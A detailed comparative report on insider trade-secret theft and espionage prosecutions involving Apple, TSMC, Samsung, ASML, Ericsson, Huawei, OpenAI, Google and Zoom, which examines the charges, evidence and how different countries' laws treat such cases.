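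Jizhong Chen's case began when a colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens inside the project's secure workspace on 11 January 2019, according to Bloomberg. Prosecutors say he admitted taking the pictures and copying about 2,000 files to a personal hard drive. He told Apple the files were an "insurance policy" in case he lost his job, but Apple then learned that he had applied to two other companies, one of them a Chinese self-driving car firm, CNN (2019) reported. Agents arrested him that month on his way to the airport, after he had said he was going to China to visit his sick father.

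Chen pleaded not guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets. The case was still pending in February 2024, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024), and any later outcome is unconfirmed.

In November 2017, Weibao Wang, a software engineer at Apple, accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company, but he did not resign from Apple for more than four months. After his last day in April 2018, Apple reviewed its logs and found that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material shortly before he left. Agents searched his home on 27 June, the same day they searched Zhang's, and found large quantities of Apple's data. Wang told them that he had no plans to travel, then flew to Guangzhou that night on a one-way ticket.

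These allegations come from the US Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets*, and no court has tested them. Prosecutors obtained a sealed indictment in April 2023 and made it public in May, almost seven years after the first alleged theft. One of its six counts concerns the project's entire "autonomy" source code, the software for driving the car.

### Theft or espionage?

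Prosecutors did not allege in any of the three Apple cases that a foreign state received the information or was meant to. The intended recipients, where prosecutors named any, were companies. Journalists have still often called the cases spying. Laursen (2019), in *Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Secrets*, wrote that prosecutors had charged Chen with "industrial espionage". That phrase usually means one company spying on another, so it is defensible but easy to confuse with the crime of economic espionage.

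Other labels are harder to defend. SiliconANGLE's *Second Chinese Apple employee arrested for stealing self-driving car secrets* (2019) called Chen an "employee/spy" the day the charge became public. It also described him as a Chinese national, though Reuters' *Apple has 'deep concerns' that ex-employees accused of theft will flee* (2019) reported that he is a US citizen who emigrated in 1991. SiliconANGLE's headline about Wang, *DOJ charges former Apple engineer with stealing self-driving car technology for China* (2023), refers to China, although the case involved a Chinese company.

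The Justice Department's publicity made such mistakes more likely. Caixin Global (2019) noted that Chen was arrested two months after the launch of the China Initiative. In 2023 the department unsealed Wang's indictment and four other cases on the day it presented a new strike force against technology theft by hostile nations, according to the Daily Journal's *Former Apple employee accused of trade secret theft flees to China* (2023). A reader could easily assume that every case announced that day involved a state.

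There are better reasons for suspicion. All three men had tickets to China or flew there, and a theft charge does not rule out a state's involvement. Chinese law also requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, so the state may be able to obtain secrets held by a private company there. At Chen's second home, agents found a 2011 Raytheon document about the Patriot missile that the US government had classified as confidential, its lowest level of secrecy.

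"This is not an espionage case," Daniel Olmos, the lawyer for Zhang and Chen, told Davila in December 2019 during an argument over electronic monitoring. He said both men had family reasons to visit China and that the Raytheon document was one piece of paper "sitting in a box somewhere". Prosecutors had raised the document to argue that Chen might flee, not to accuse him of passing it to anyone.

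On the public evidence, Olmos is right. If a Chinese employer's legal duties were enough to make a theft espionage, almost every engineer who took files to a Chinese company would be a spy. Courts have required more than that. Hanjuan Jin was not convicted of espionage even though she worked for a company that supplied the Chinese military, and nobody has shown that the companies in the Apple cases did anything similar.

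## Convictions and trials outside the United States

In Taiwan, taking the secrets of an officially listed technology in order to use them abroad is a national security crime, even when only a private company benefits. Daniel Olmos's argument in defense of the Apple engineers, that nobody had tied them to a foreign state, would be much weaker there. Other countries also treat such cases differently from the United States. A Dutch court jailed a chip engineer for breaking sanctions against Russia, while Sweden and Poland relied on laws written for traditional spies.

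### Taiwan's list of protected technologies

Taiwan's economy depends on exports of advanced chips, and its leading chipmaker is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which supplies Nvidia and Apple. In May 2022 the legislature amended the National Security Act to protect what it called national core critical technologies. According to Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act*, a law firm's briefing, the act forbids infringing a trade secret in one of these technologies in either of two situations:

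- The offender acts for a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force, or for a body that one of them set up or substantially controls.
- The offender intends to use the technology in a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau.

In Taiwan's National Security Act, the rule about acting for a foreign power closely resembles the American crime of economic espionage. The rule about use abroad goes much further, because it applies equally to a state laboratory in Beijing and a private company in Tokyo. Infringement includes obtaining a secret improperly, copying it, using it, disclosing it, and keeping it after its owner has said to delete it (*國家安全法*, in 全國法規資料庫, Taiwan's official database of laws). Attempts are also crimes.

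Officials make the national security judgement before any theft, when they decide which technologies the country must protect. In American espionage trials, a jury or judge must decide afterwards which government the thief intended to benefit.

The first list came out in December 2023 and named 22 technologies in five industries, Taipei Times (2023) reported. Its chip entries covered packaging different kinds of chip together and manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or finer. (The figure now labels a generation of chipmaking rather than a measurement, and smaller numbers are newer.) People who help China or a hostile foreign force obtain such secrets face five to 12 years in prison. Courts can also fine an employer whose staff commit the crime in the course of their work. A companion amendment requires people who worked on a listed technology with substantial government funding in the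 past three years to get official permission before visiting mainland China.

Some lawyers doubted that the law would work. In September 2023 the prosecutor Liu Yi-chun complained that convictions were much harder because the information had to be both a trade secret and part of a listed technology (Taipei Times, 2023). She preferred South Korea's approach, where unauthorised access to a protected technology is itself a crime.

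### The TSMC photographs

Chen Li-ming worked at TSMC on yield, the share of chips that come out usable. He then joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, a subsidiary of Japan's largest maker of chip manufacturing equipment. Tokyo Electron wanted TSMC to choose its etching machines, which carve circuit patterns, for mass production of 2-nanometre chips.

In August 2023 Chen met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu. Wu opened a file of 2-nanometre trade secrets on his work laptop, according to the court's summary of the facts, which Domino Theory reported. Over the following months Chen repeatedly asked Wu and another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, to open internal documents so he could photograph them with his phone.

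A fourth engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, was not authorized to open the database he wanted. Between May 2024 and June 2025 he logged in with an unwitting colleague's account and sent photographs of the screen to Chen Li-ming. These details come from *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Photographing a screen creates no copied file for security software to detect, and using someone else's account makes the access logs identify the wrong person.

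TSMC nevertheless found irregularities in an internal investigation and reported them to the authorities on 8 July 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). The initial reason for its suspicion is unconfirmed. Later that month prosecutors obtained court approval to hold Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko incommunicado, and the press had reported the case by 5 August. The disclosure gap was about two years, of which only four weeks came after TSMC's report.

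Prosecutors indicted the three men on 27 August. By January 2026 they had also charged Chen Wei-chieh, Tokyo Electron Taiwan and Lu Yi-yin, an employee of the company who had deleted some of Chen Li-ming's photographs. The deleted images later reappeared for unknown reasons. Lu told her employer, which informed the investigators, according to *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

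The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its judgment on 27 April 2026.

| Defendant | Position | Penalty sought | Penalty imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Former TSMC engineer at Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 14 years | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | TSMC engineer | Unconfirmed | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | TSMC engineer | 9 years | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping | TSMC engineer | 7 years | 2 years |
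| Lu Yi-yin | Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee | Unconfirmed | 10 months, suspended, and NT$1 million |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Employer of Chen Li-ming and Lu | NT$120 million | NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), suspended on conditions |

The company can avoid the fine by paying the same amount, two-thirds to TSMC as compensation and the rest to the treasury. Prosecutors had accused it of failing to supervise Chen Li-ming properly, and investigators had found TSMC's secrets in the company's cloud storage. After the first indictments, its Japanese parent said it did not tolerate illegal conduct and had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached third parties.

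On 30 July 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh, which made their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Wu, Ko and the prosecutors had not appealed. Lu's appeal was still pending.

All four engineers' convictions rested on intent to use the secrets abroad. World Journal calls the judgment the first under the amended provisions on core technologies. The court also convicted Chen Li-ming and Wu of a similar crime that covers ordinary trade secrets, probably because some of the material was not on the list of core technologies or because they took it before the list existed. Chen's employer was in Taiwan and wanted to sell machines to a Taiwanese customer, so the link abroad is less obvious than it would be for an engineer who moved to China. The link was presumably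 the employer's parent company in Japan, which would have used the information to improve its equipment.

Nobody alleged that the Japanese government was involved, so the case fails the recipient test, and American prosecutors could not have charged economic espionage. They could have charged theft, but would have had to prove that Chen intended to injure TSMC or knew that he would. His lawyers could have argued that he was helping a supplier build better machines for TSMC. Prosecutors could have replied that a supplier with a customer's secret test results has an unfair advantage over its competitors and in negotiations with the customer.

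Chen's sentence was about ten times as long as Linwei Ding's, although Ding was preparing to compete with Google, whereas Chen's new employer wanted TSMC as a customer. Liu's worry about convictions proved unfounded here, but the case favoured prosecutors because TSMC complained quickly and 2-nanometre chipmaking was well within the listed category.

### South Korea and CXMT

South Korea also protects designated technologies under its Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. Prosecutors there have charged several former Samsung Electronics employees over memory-chip technology that allegedly went to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company. Like Fujian Jinhua, the customer in the Micron case, CXMT was set up to give China its own supply of DRAM.

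Prosecutors alleged that a former Samsung manager, whom the Korean press identified only by the surname Kim, took Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process to CXMT after moving there in 2016. His arrest became public about seven years later, in December 2023. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced him to seven years in prison. The final result of his appeal is unconfirmed, as is who first noticed the leak.

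In December 2025 prosecutors announced charges against ten people over a newer generation of Samsung's DRAM. They alleged that a researcher had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before leaving, which software that looks for unusual downloads would not detect. They also alleged that SK Hynix's technology reached CXMT through a supplier. Any verdicts or replies from the defendants remain unconfirmed.

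None of these prosecutions required proof that the Chinese government had directed the accused. Even with such proof, prosecutors could not have used South Korea's espionage law at the time, because it covered only spying for an "enemy state", which in practice meant North Korea. Spying for China could still break other laws.

Lawmakers have since widened the crime of espionage to include spying for other foreign countries. The change cannot apply to earlier conduct because the constitution forbids punishing acts that were not crimes at the time. For later conduct, prosecutors who want an espionage conviction will probably have to connect the recipient to a state, as American prosecutors must. The older technology law will often remain the easier charge.

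### A sanctions case in Rotterdam

German Aksenov, a Russian engineer, worked in the Dutch chip industry from 2015 to 2024. His employers included ASML, a leading maker of chip manufacturing equipment, and the chipmaker NXP. Prosecutors alleged that he downloaded technical files from both companies' servers onto a USB drive and a hard disk. They said he was expected to give them to an agent of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) in Moscow, according to The Moscow Times (2025). He denied the charges.

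On 10 July 2025 the Rotterdam District Court sentenced him to three years in prison for computer trespass and for breaking European Union sanctions by giving technical assistance to a person in Russia or for use there. The evidence concerned files on making microchips that he had shared through Google Drive and Telegram between January 2023 and August 2024, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025), a law firm's summary of the judgment.

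The court acquitted him of carrying similar files to Russia on USB sticks. Associated Press (2025) reported that the court also acquitted him of taking payment for the information, and Reuters (2025) reported that the lack of evidence of payment reduced his sentence.

He was therefore acquitted of the parts of the accusation that most resembled espionage. The Moscow Times wrote that he had transferred technology "to Russian intelligence", but the crime he was convicted of does not require that, and sharing the technology with a private chip factory in Russia would have been equally illegal. The Insider's *Dutch court jails Russian engineer for 3 years over tech espionage* describes him as guilty of stealing trade secrets, which is also inexact, because the sanctions apply to sharing technology whether or not it is secret.

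The age of the information did not help Aksenov's defence. The Dutch judges reasoned that outdated files can be of great value to a country that knows much less about the subject. In Chicago, Judge Castillo had treated the age of Motorola's phone system as a reason to doubt that Hanjuan Jin meant to help the Chinese military. The Dutch judges were explaining why Aksenov's offence was serious enough for prison, and did not have to decide what he hoped Russia would gain. They stressed the danger of helping a country at war.

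Prosecutors could probably have used export-control law, which restricts the sale and transfer of sensitive technology, instead of sanctions. A lawyer named Amar told the trade-controls journal WorldECR (2025) that they chose sanctions "probably for technical reasons of Dutch criminal law".

Who first noticed the transfers has not been confirmed. NXP told Reuters that it had cooperated with prosecutors, while ASML declined to comment. The date of the arrest is also uncertain. Reuters gives August 2023 and says he had been in custody since, which cannot be right if he was still sharing files a year later. The Insider gives December 2024, but that may be when the case reached the press. August 2024, when the transfers ended, fits the judgment best.

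If either of the later dates is right, the public learned of the case almost two years after the first transfer. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, named Aksenov before the verdict. The published judgment did not name him because Dutch courts normally leave out defendants' names. He had two weeks to appeal, and whether he did is unconfirmed. The Netherlands will bar him from entering the country for 20 years after he serves his sentence.

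### Ericsson and Huawei under spying laws

In an earlier Swedish case, police arrested current and former employees of Ericsson, the telecommunications company, in November 2002 on suspicion of passing its information to Russian intelligence. The security police had caught one of them, a former engineer, meeting a Russian intelligence officer. The arrests became public almost at once, and the government expelled two Russian diplomats. In 2003 a Stockholm court convicted the engineer of aggravated espionage and sentenced him to eight years in prison. The final outcomes for the other suspects are unconfirmed. The date of the first transfer is also unconfirmed, so the disclosure gap cannot be measured.

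Swedish espionage law concerns information that could harm the country's defence or security if it reached a foreign power, so commercial value alone is not enough. Prosecutors therefore had to prove a kind of harm that no American trade-secret charge requires. Such harm was plausible because Ericsson also built military radar. The meeting with a Russian officer largely established who was to receive the information, which prosecutors in the Ding and Jin cases could not prove to the judge's satisfaction.

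Polish prosecutors also accused a telecommunications company employee, but they did not claim that he had stolen from the company. On 8 January 2019 Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) arrested Wang Weijing, a sales director at the Chinese company Huawei. It also arrested Piotr Durbajło, a Polish cybersecurity expert who had once worked for the ABW. According to Courthouse News, Polish state television reported within days that Durbajło had been a deputy director in the ABW's information security department and that Wang had previously worked at a Chinese consulate.

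The investigation began with a formal notice from the head of the ABW, according to the agency's *Akt oskarżenia przeciwko Piotrowi D. i Weijingowi W*. Prosecutors indicted both men on 16 November 2020 for taking part in Chinese intelligence activity against Poland, which carries three to 15 years in prison. Reuters reported that prosecutors accused Wang of spying for more than seven years under cover of his job, partly to strengthen Huawei's position. On that account, the disclosure gap was at least seven years. The agency may have known about him for part of that time, because counterintelligence services sometimes watch a suspect to learn about his contacts before seeking an arrest.

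Both men pleaded not guilty. Huawei dismissed Wang soon after his arrest, saying that the allegations had damaged its reputation and had nothing to do with the company, according to BetaNews. The distinction between Wang's alleged conduct and Huawei's was important because the United States was then pressing its allies to keep Huawei equipment out of their 5G networks. A conviction would show that one employee worked for Chinese intelligence, but not that Huawei knew or that its equipment was unsafe.

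The trial opened in Warsaw on 1 June 2021. At the prosecutors' request, the court closed it to the public and journalists (Associated Press, *Huawei ex-director on trial in Poland on China spying charge*, 2021). The next day the court released Wang after almost two and a half years in custody. Prosecutors appealed, and on 29 July the ABW arrested him again on the court's orders (ABW, *Weijing W. ponownie zatrzymany*). More than five years after the trial opened, its outcome is still unconfirmed.

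Wang's case meets all three criteria used for American cases, since he worked for a large technology company and prosecutors alleged that a foreign state was to benefit. But the alleged victim was the Polish state, with the company as his cover, so the case is little evidence of how well technology companies protect their own secrets.

### Why the totals are hard to compare

| Case | Main law used | What prosecutors had to prove about the recipient | Longest known sentence |
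|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan | National Security Act | Intended use outside Taiwan | 10 years |
| Samsung and CXMT, South Korea | Industrial technology law | Intended use in a foreign country | 7 years, before appeal |
| ASML and NXP, Netherlands | Sanctions against Russia | A person in Russia, or use there | 3 years |
| Ericsson, Sweden | Espionage | A foreign power | 8 years |
| Huawei, Poland | Participation in foreign intelligence | A foreign intelligence service | No confirmed verdict |

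The same facts could lead to a different result under these rules. If Taiwan's law had applied to Linwei Ding and Google's designs had been on the list, prosecutors would have had to prove only that he meant to use the designs in China when he copied them. He was already discussing a job with a Beijing company when the uploads began, so it would not have mattered that his interest in state customers came later.

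If Aksenov had sent the same files to a private company in a country under no sanctions, the main Dutch charge would not have applied. Prosecutors would have had to show a breach of export controls or rely on the computer trespass.

A count of espionage convictions would therefore include the Ericsson engineer but not Aksenov, though prosecutors accused him of working with an FSB agent. A count of national security convictions would add four TSMC engineers who were helping a Japanese supplier. South Korea's espionage total for years before its law changed would include nobody who spied only for China. The American total depends partly on whether senior officials approved the espionage charge, and it omits cases brought under sanctions or export-control laws.

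Differences in what courts make public further distort the comparison. American filings include the defendant's name, Dutch courts publish judgments without it, and the Polish court heard its case in closed session.

Sentences are also hard to compare, because they depend partly on what each legislature wanted to protect. Chen Li-ming received ten years for helping a private supplier in a friendly country, while Hao Zhang received 18 months for economic espionage that a Chinese state university sponsored.

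## Charges not yet tried: OpenAI, Google and Iran, and Zoom

In October 2026 a magistrate judge in San Francisco ordered Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, jailed until his trial, but released him five weeks later. No court has yet decided whether Alfozan hid a recorder in an executive meeting room, or why he might have done it. Two other American cases with a foreign connection also have no known verdict, one against three chip engineers in California and the other against a Zoom employee in China.

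| Accused | Employer | Charge | Foreign state's alleged part | Last confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | OpenAI | Intercepting speech | None in the charge | Released on bond, with prosecutors asking to jail him again |
| Samaneh Ghandali, Soroor Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi | Google and two unnamed companies | Theft of trade secrets, and obstruction | None in the charge, though some files were allegedly opened in Iran | First court appearance, February 2026 |
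| Xinjiang Jin | Zoom | Conspiracies to harass people and to misuse identity data | Chinese officials allegedly directed him | Outside US custody |

### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, has lived in California since 2015 and has degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Berkeley, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). He joined OpenAI in July 2025 as an engineer on its product team. His salary was $385,000 a year, and he received a $2.2 million share grant when he joined, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

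On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recorder plugged into the back of a television in a meeting room that executives used. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. According to the Justice Department, people in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

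Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We used our models to understand the device and where it had come from." The models' contribution is unconfirmed. Much of the other evidence came from ordinary security work. The conference room had no camera at first, but cameras elsewhere in the building filmed Alfozan near it about six times in September, although he had no authority to use the room or attend meetings there. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him on 5 October coming in and checking behind the television.

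Around the same day, security staff opened a bag he had left unattended in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) captioned a picture from 5 October as showing Alfozan planting the device, but OpenAI had found the first recorder five days earlier.

Investigators also had records of questions typed into two software tools. Before 28 September, Alfozan allegedly asked a workplace tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, where its senior leaders sat, and its meetings with outside partners. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build, hide and remotely operate a recorder, according to The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*. Some of these questions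 included an identifying number for the device in the meeting room.

That number ties the account very closely to the recorder, but the account's link to Alfozan is weaker. Prosecutors say that his wife's account shared several identifiers with his own, which would fit a couple using the same computer or home network. Press accounts of the complaint do not name the chatbot. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI could plausibly have traced the device by searching its own records for the number.

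OpenAI took its findings to the FBI, and agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors unsealed the complaint on 13 October, less than three weeks after the first chatbot question. By comparison, 21 months passed before the public heard about Linwei Ding.

On the day the case became public, OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), source code or customer data. That is some reassurance, since a competitor with the weights could run the model itself, but the statement was early and did not cover what people had said in the meeting room. Conversations between executives can reveal which research has worked and what the company plans to do next.

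### The interception charge

Prosecutors charged Alfozan under the federal wiretap law, which Congress passed in 1968 and which also covers hidden microphones. The law makes it a crime to deliberately use a device to intercept a private conversation, or to try to. The speakers must have had good reason to expect privacy, as executives behind a closed door would. Prosecutors must also show a link to interstate commerce, which recording on the premises of a business like OpenAI normally provides.

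Prosecutors do not have to show that the conversation contained a trade secret or who was meant to hear it. An attempt is enough, so they could win even if the recorder never worked. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a $250,000 fine and three years of supervised release.

The main exception in federal law generally lets a participant record a conversation without telling the others, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. (California law is stricter and requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.) It therefore matters a lot that Alfozan was not part of the executives' meetings. A recording of his own team's weekly meeting might break company rules and California law without supporting the federal charge.

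When officials announced the arrest, FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting such technology one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, spoke of people "who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint", although the complaint did not charge theft. As IANS's *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder* noted, the authorities had not publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government or that Saudi Arabia directed or took part in the alleged conduct.

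### The royal, the searches and the one-way ticket

In a memorandum on 18 October, the day before a hearing on whether to keep Alfozan in jail, prosecutors said he had exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October. They said the royal, whom they did not name, wanted him to come home and work on a Saudi AI project.

In a May message, the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors took as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). He added that he would stay until his OpenAI shares vested.

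Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that Alfozan was also applying to a leadership programme at the Misk Foundation in Riyadh. The Saudi aide who gave Ahmad Abouammo the watch in the Twitter case ran the same foundation. It's a large charity with many applicants, so the coincidence proves very little about Alfozan.

Investigators also said in the memorandum that Alfozan had searched OpenAI's internal systems for meetings with Saudi government officials. His phone held photographs of at least one other hidden recorder and of electronic equipment in other meeting rooms, and his notes suggested that he meant to collect the devices before he left the company. OpenAI executives met government officials in that room around the time the recorder was in place. The officials' country is unconfirmed.

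Prosecutors also thought he was about to leave the country. He, his wife and their three-month-old son had one-way tickets from San Francisco to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after his arrest. His wife and son left without him on 10 October. Prosecutors said a Saudi military official had bought their business-class tickets.

The job offer is weak evidence of spying. Saudi Arabia is trying to build an AI industry and would naturally recruit Saudi engineers in California. In the messages that reporters have quoted, no one asks Alfozan for anything from OpenAI. In the Twitter case, by contrast, the aide sent Abouammo a dossier on the account he was looking up, and then a great deal of money. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged that anyone paid Alfozan for recordings.

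The searches for Saudi meetings are more suggestive because they connect OpenAI's confidential business with the country that was recruiting him. They still have at least two explanations, since both a spy and a man negotiating for a job on a Saudi AI project would want to know what OpenAI and the Saudi government were discussing. Prosecutors left the motive open in the memorandum and said the investigation might lead to "additional serious charges", according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

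### What the defence says

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. When the charge became public, the defence asked people to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). His lawyers have since focused on the claim that he was preparing to flee.

His lawyers told the court that he had been a permanent resident since 2020 and would soon become a citizen. He had travelled to Saudi Arabia and back 20 times in five years, and his son is American. He was due to start parental leave in October, and CBS News reported that it would last two months. His wife's permission to work had ended, and she had to leave the United States by 12 October, the date of the family's original flight. His lawyers said that she had since obtained permission to return as early as 20 October.

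This gives an ordinary reason for the date of the flight but does less to explain why his own ticket was one-way. It also doesn't explain why he would carry a recorder to work a week before leaving, which the defence did not try to explain at the bail hearing.

Further details also make the military official look less suspicious. According to Metz and Mekelburg, he was a Saudi naval officer and the brother-in-law of Alfozan's wife. The Saudi consulate had separately booked her a seat for 11 October and cancelled it after the officer found an earlier flight. A relative would understandably help a young mother whose husband the police had just arrested. Family ties don't explain the consulate's help as easily, although consulates do assist citizens in trouble.

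Prosecutors had pointed to several electronic devices in Alfozan's home, which his lawyers said monitored the heating, the water and the cat's litter box. In the statements reporters have quoted, the lawyers have not explained the recorder at OpenAI. They don't have to do so before trial, and many defence lawyers would advise against it because prosecutors could adapt their case to the explanation. David Rizk, who now represents Alfozan, expects "most or all of the government's concerns" to "prove illusory", The Times of Israel reported.

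### Detention, release and a request to reverse it

At the hearing on 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse had to decide whether any release conditions would reliably ensure that Alfozan returned to court. The prosecution argued that he was also a danger to the community, but Tse based his decision on the risk of flight. The Saudi offer of help seriously hurt the defence's case.

The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had written that it would cover Alfozan's entire bond. Tse asked, "Even if I set it at $10 million?" and compared the letter to a blank cheque, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Alfozan's lawyers offered all of his own wealth, about $1 million, but Tse doubted that losing it would be a real sacrifice if Alfozan fled and the consulate could pay him back. Tse ordered him held until at least 6 November.

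In mid-November, Rizk filed a new request for release, relying on prosecutors' concession that they had no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the request "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They also cited Alfozan's wealth and Saudi ties.

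Prosecutors presented new evidence at the hearing on 24 November. Prosecutor Nick Parker said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and that there was certainly "trade-secret material" on Alfozan's computer. The meetings took place in September, and some touched on subjects that prosecutors regard as possible trade secrets, according to Infobae's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026).

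This can be reconciled with the statement, days earlier, that prosecutors were not aware of any evidence that he had stolen trade secrets. Engineers handle their employer's secrets every day, and having a secret on a computer is not theft without an intent to benefit someone else at the owner's expense. But if prosecutors can show that he secretly recorded meetings at which people discussed trade secrets, they will be much closer to a theft charge than they were in October.

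Prosecutors say the recorder behind the television was in place for only about two days. It might have produced dozens of short files in that time. If it didn't, some of the recordings came from another device, another room or a phone on the table in a meeting that Alfozan attended. It is unconfirmed which of these happened, and each would have different consequences under the wiretap law.

Tse nevertheless released him. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said. "The government doesn't have that." The bond was again about $1 million, but this time Alfozan had to put up $500,000 and three old friends guaranteed the rest. That partly answered the judge's October question about who stood to lose. Alfozan also has to wear an ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California. He may not contact OpenAI employees or see company information, except what his defence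 needs.

Prosecutors presented substantial proof of ties to the Saudi government, including a letter from the consulate, but no proof that those ties had anything to do with the recorder. The Jerusalem Post incorrectly wrote that they had presented "no proof of ties to the Saudi government".

Prosecutors tried again the next day to have Alfozan detained. Tse is a magistrate judge, though several news reports say district judge, so prosecutors could ask a district judge to review the release order afresh. In their motion of 25 November, they argued that Alfozan's extensive communications with Saudi officials gave him a reason to abandon the United States, and that he had as little incentive to stay as when Tse first detained him.

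KQED reported that the court would hear the request on 3 December. The result is unconfirmed, so the release order of 24 November is the latest known ruling. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for more time.

### Three chip engineers and a trip to Iran

In February 2026 prosecutors in the same federal district charged three engineers from San Jose in a case involving Google and Iran. Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali all worked on processors for mobile devices. Both sisters worked at Google and later moved to another company, which the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* calls Company 3. Khosravi worked for a different firm, Company 2.

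Prosecutors allege that while the sisters were at Google, they sent hundreds of its files to messaging platform channels named after each of the three defendants. Some of the files contained trade secrets about processor security and cryptography, which protect the data on a phone. Copies later turned up on personal devices, Khosravi's work device at Company 2 and Soroor Ghandali's work device at Company 3.

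Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She then signed a sworn statement that she had not shared confidential information outside Google. Prosecutors say the statement was false. Four months later, Google also obtained a signed assurance from Linwei Ding, which proved unreliable.

After signing, she and Khosravi allegedly looked up how to delete messages and how long a phone company keeps them. Over the following months, they allegedly photographed hundreds of screens showing Google's and Company 2's information. The TSMC engineers in Taiwan also photographed screens.

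The couple flew to Iran in December 2023. The night before, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen showing Company 2's trade secrets. While they were in Iran, a device linked to her opened those photographs, and Khosravi opened other Company 2 material.

The department's headline refers to "transferring confidential data to unauthorized locations, including Iran". According to the detailed allegations, the defendants themselves opened files in Iran, and those files belonged to Company 2, not Google. The department's announcement names no Iranian official, company or institute as a recipient.

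The grand jury indicted all three for conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction, but not for economic espionage. Prosecutors also announced no charge under American sanctions on Iran, although the sanctions restrict sending technology there and do not require proof that the information was secret. A Dutch court convicted German Aksenov under comparable European rules for sharing chip files with Russia. Looking at one's own photographs in a hotel or a parent's flat in Tehran is a much weaker basis for such a charge than sending files to someone who lives there.

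On the public record, theft to benefit the engineers' careers or new employers is at least as good an explanation as theft for Iran. The copies on the two companies' work devices support the first explanation. A trip to Iran by people with relatives there would be unremarkable, but a family visit would not easily explain photographing a screen the night before. As in any case, prosecutors may know more than they have charged.

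The obstruction count carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for each theft count. The public learned of the case about two and a half years after Google detected the alleged conduct. The defendants' pleas, their answers to the allegations and any court proceedings since February 2026 are unconfirmed.

### Zoom's contact with the Chinese authorities

Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Xinjiang Jin, also known as Julien Jin, in December 2020. Jin worked in China for Zoom, the American video-meeting company, and was its main contact with Chinese police and intelligence agencies. China had blocked Zoom in September 2019, and the company said that one condition for restoring service was naming someone to handle official requests. Like Abouammo at Twitter, Jin could talk to foreign officials as a normal part of his job.

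In May and June 2020, people in the United States and elsewhere held video meetings to mark the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. According to the complaint, Jin and others ended at least four of them at the request of Chinese officials. To justify this to Zoom's American staff, they allegedly opened fake accounts in other people's names to make it appear that the hosts supported terrorism, incited violence or shared child abuse images.

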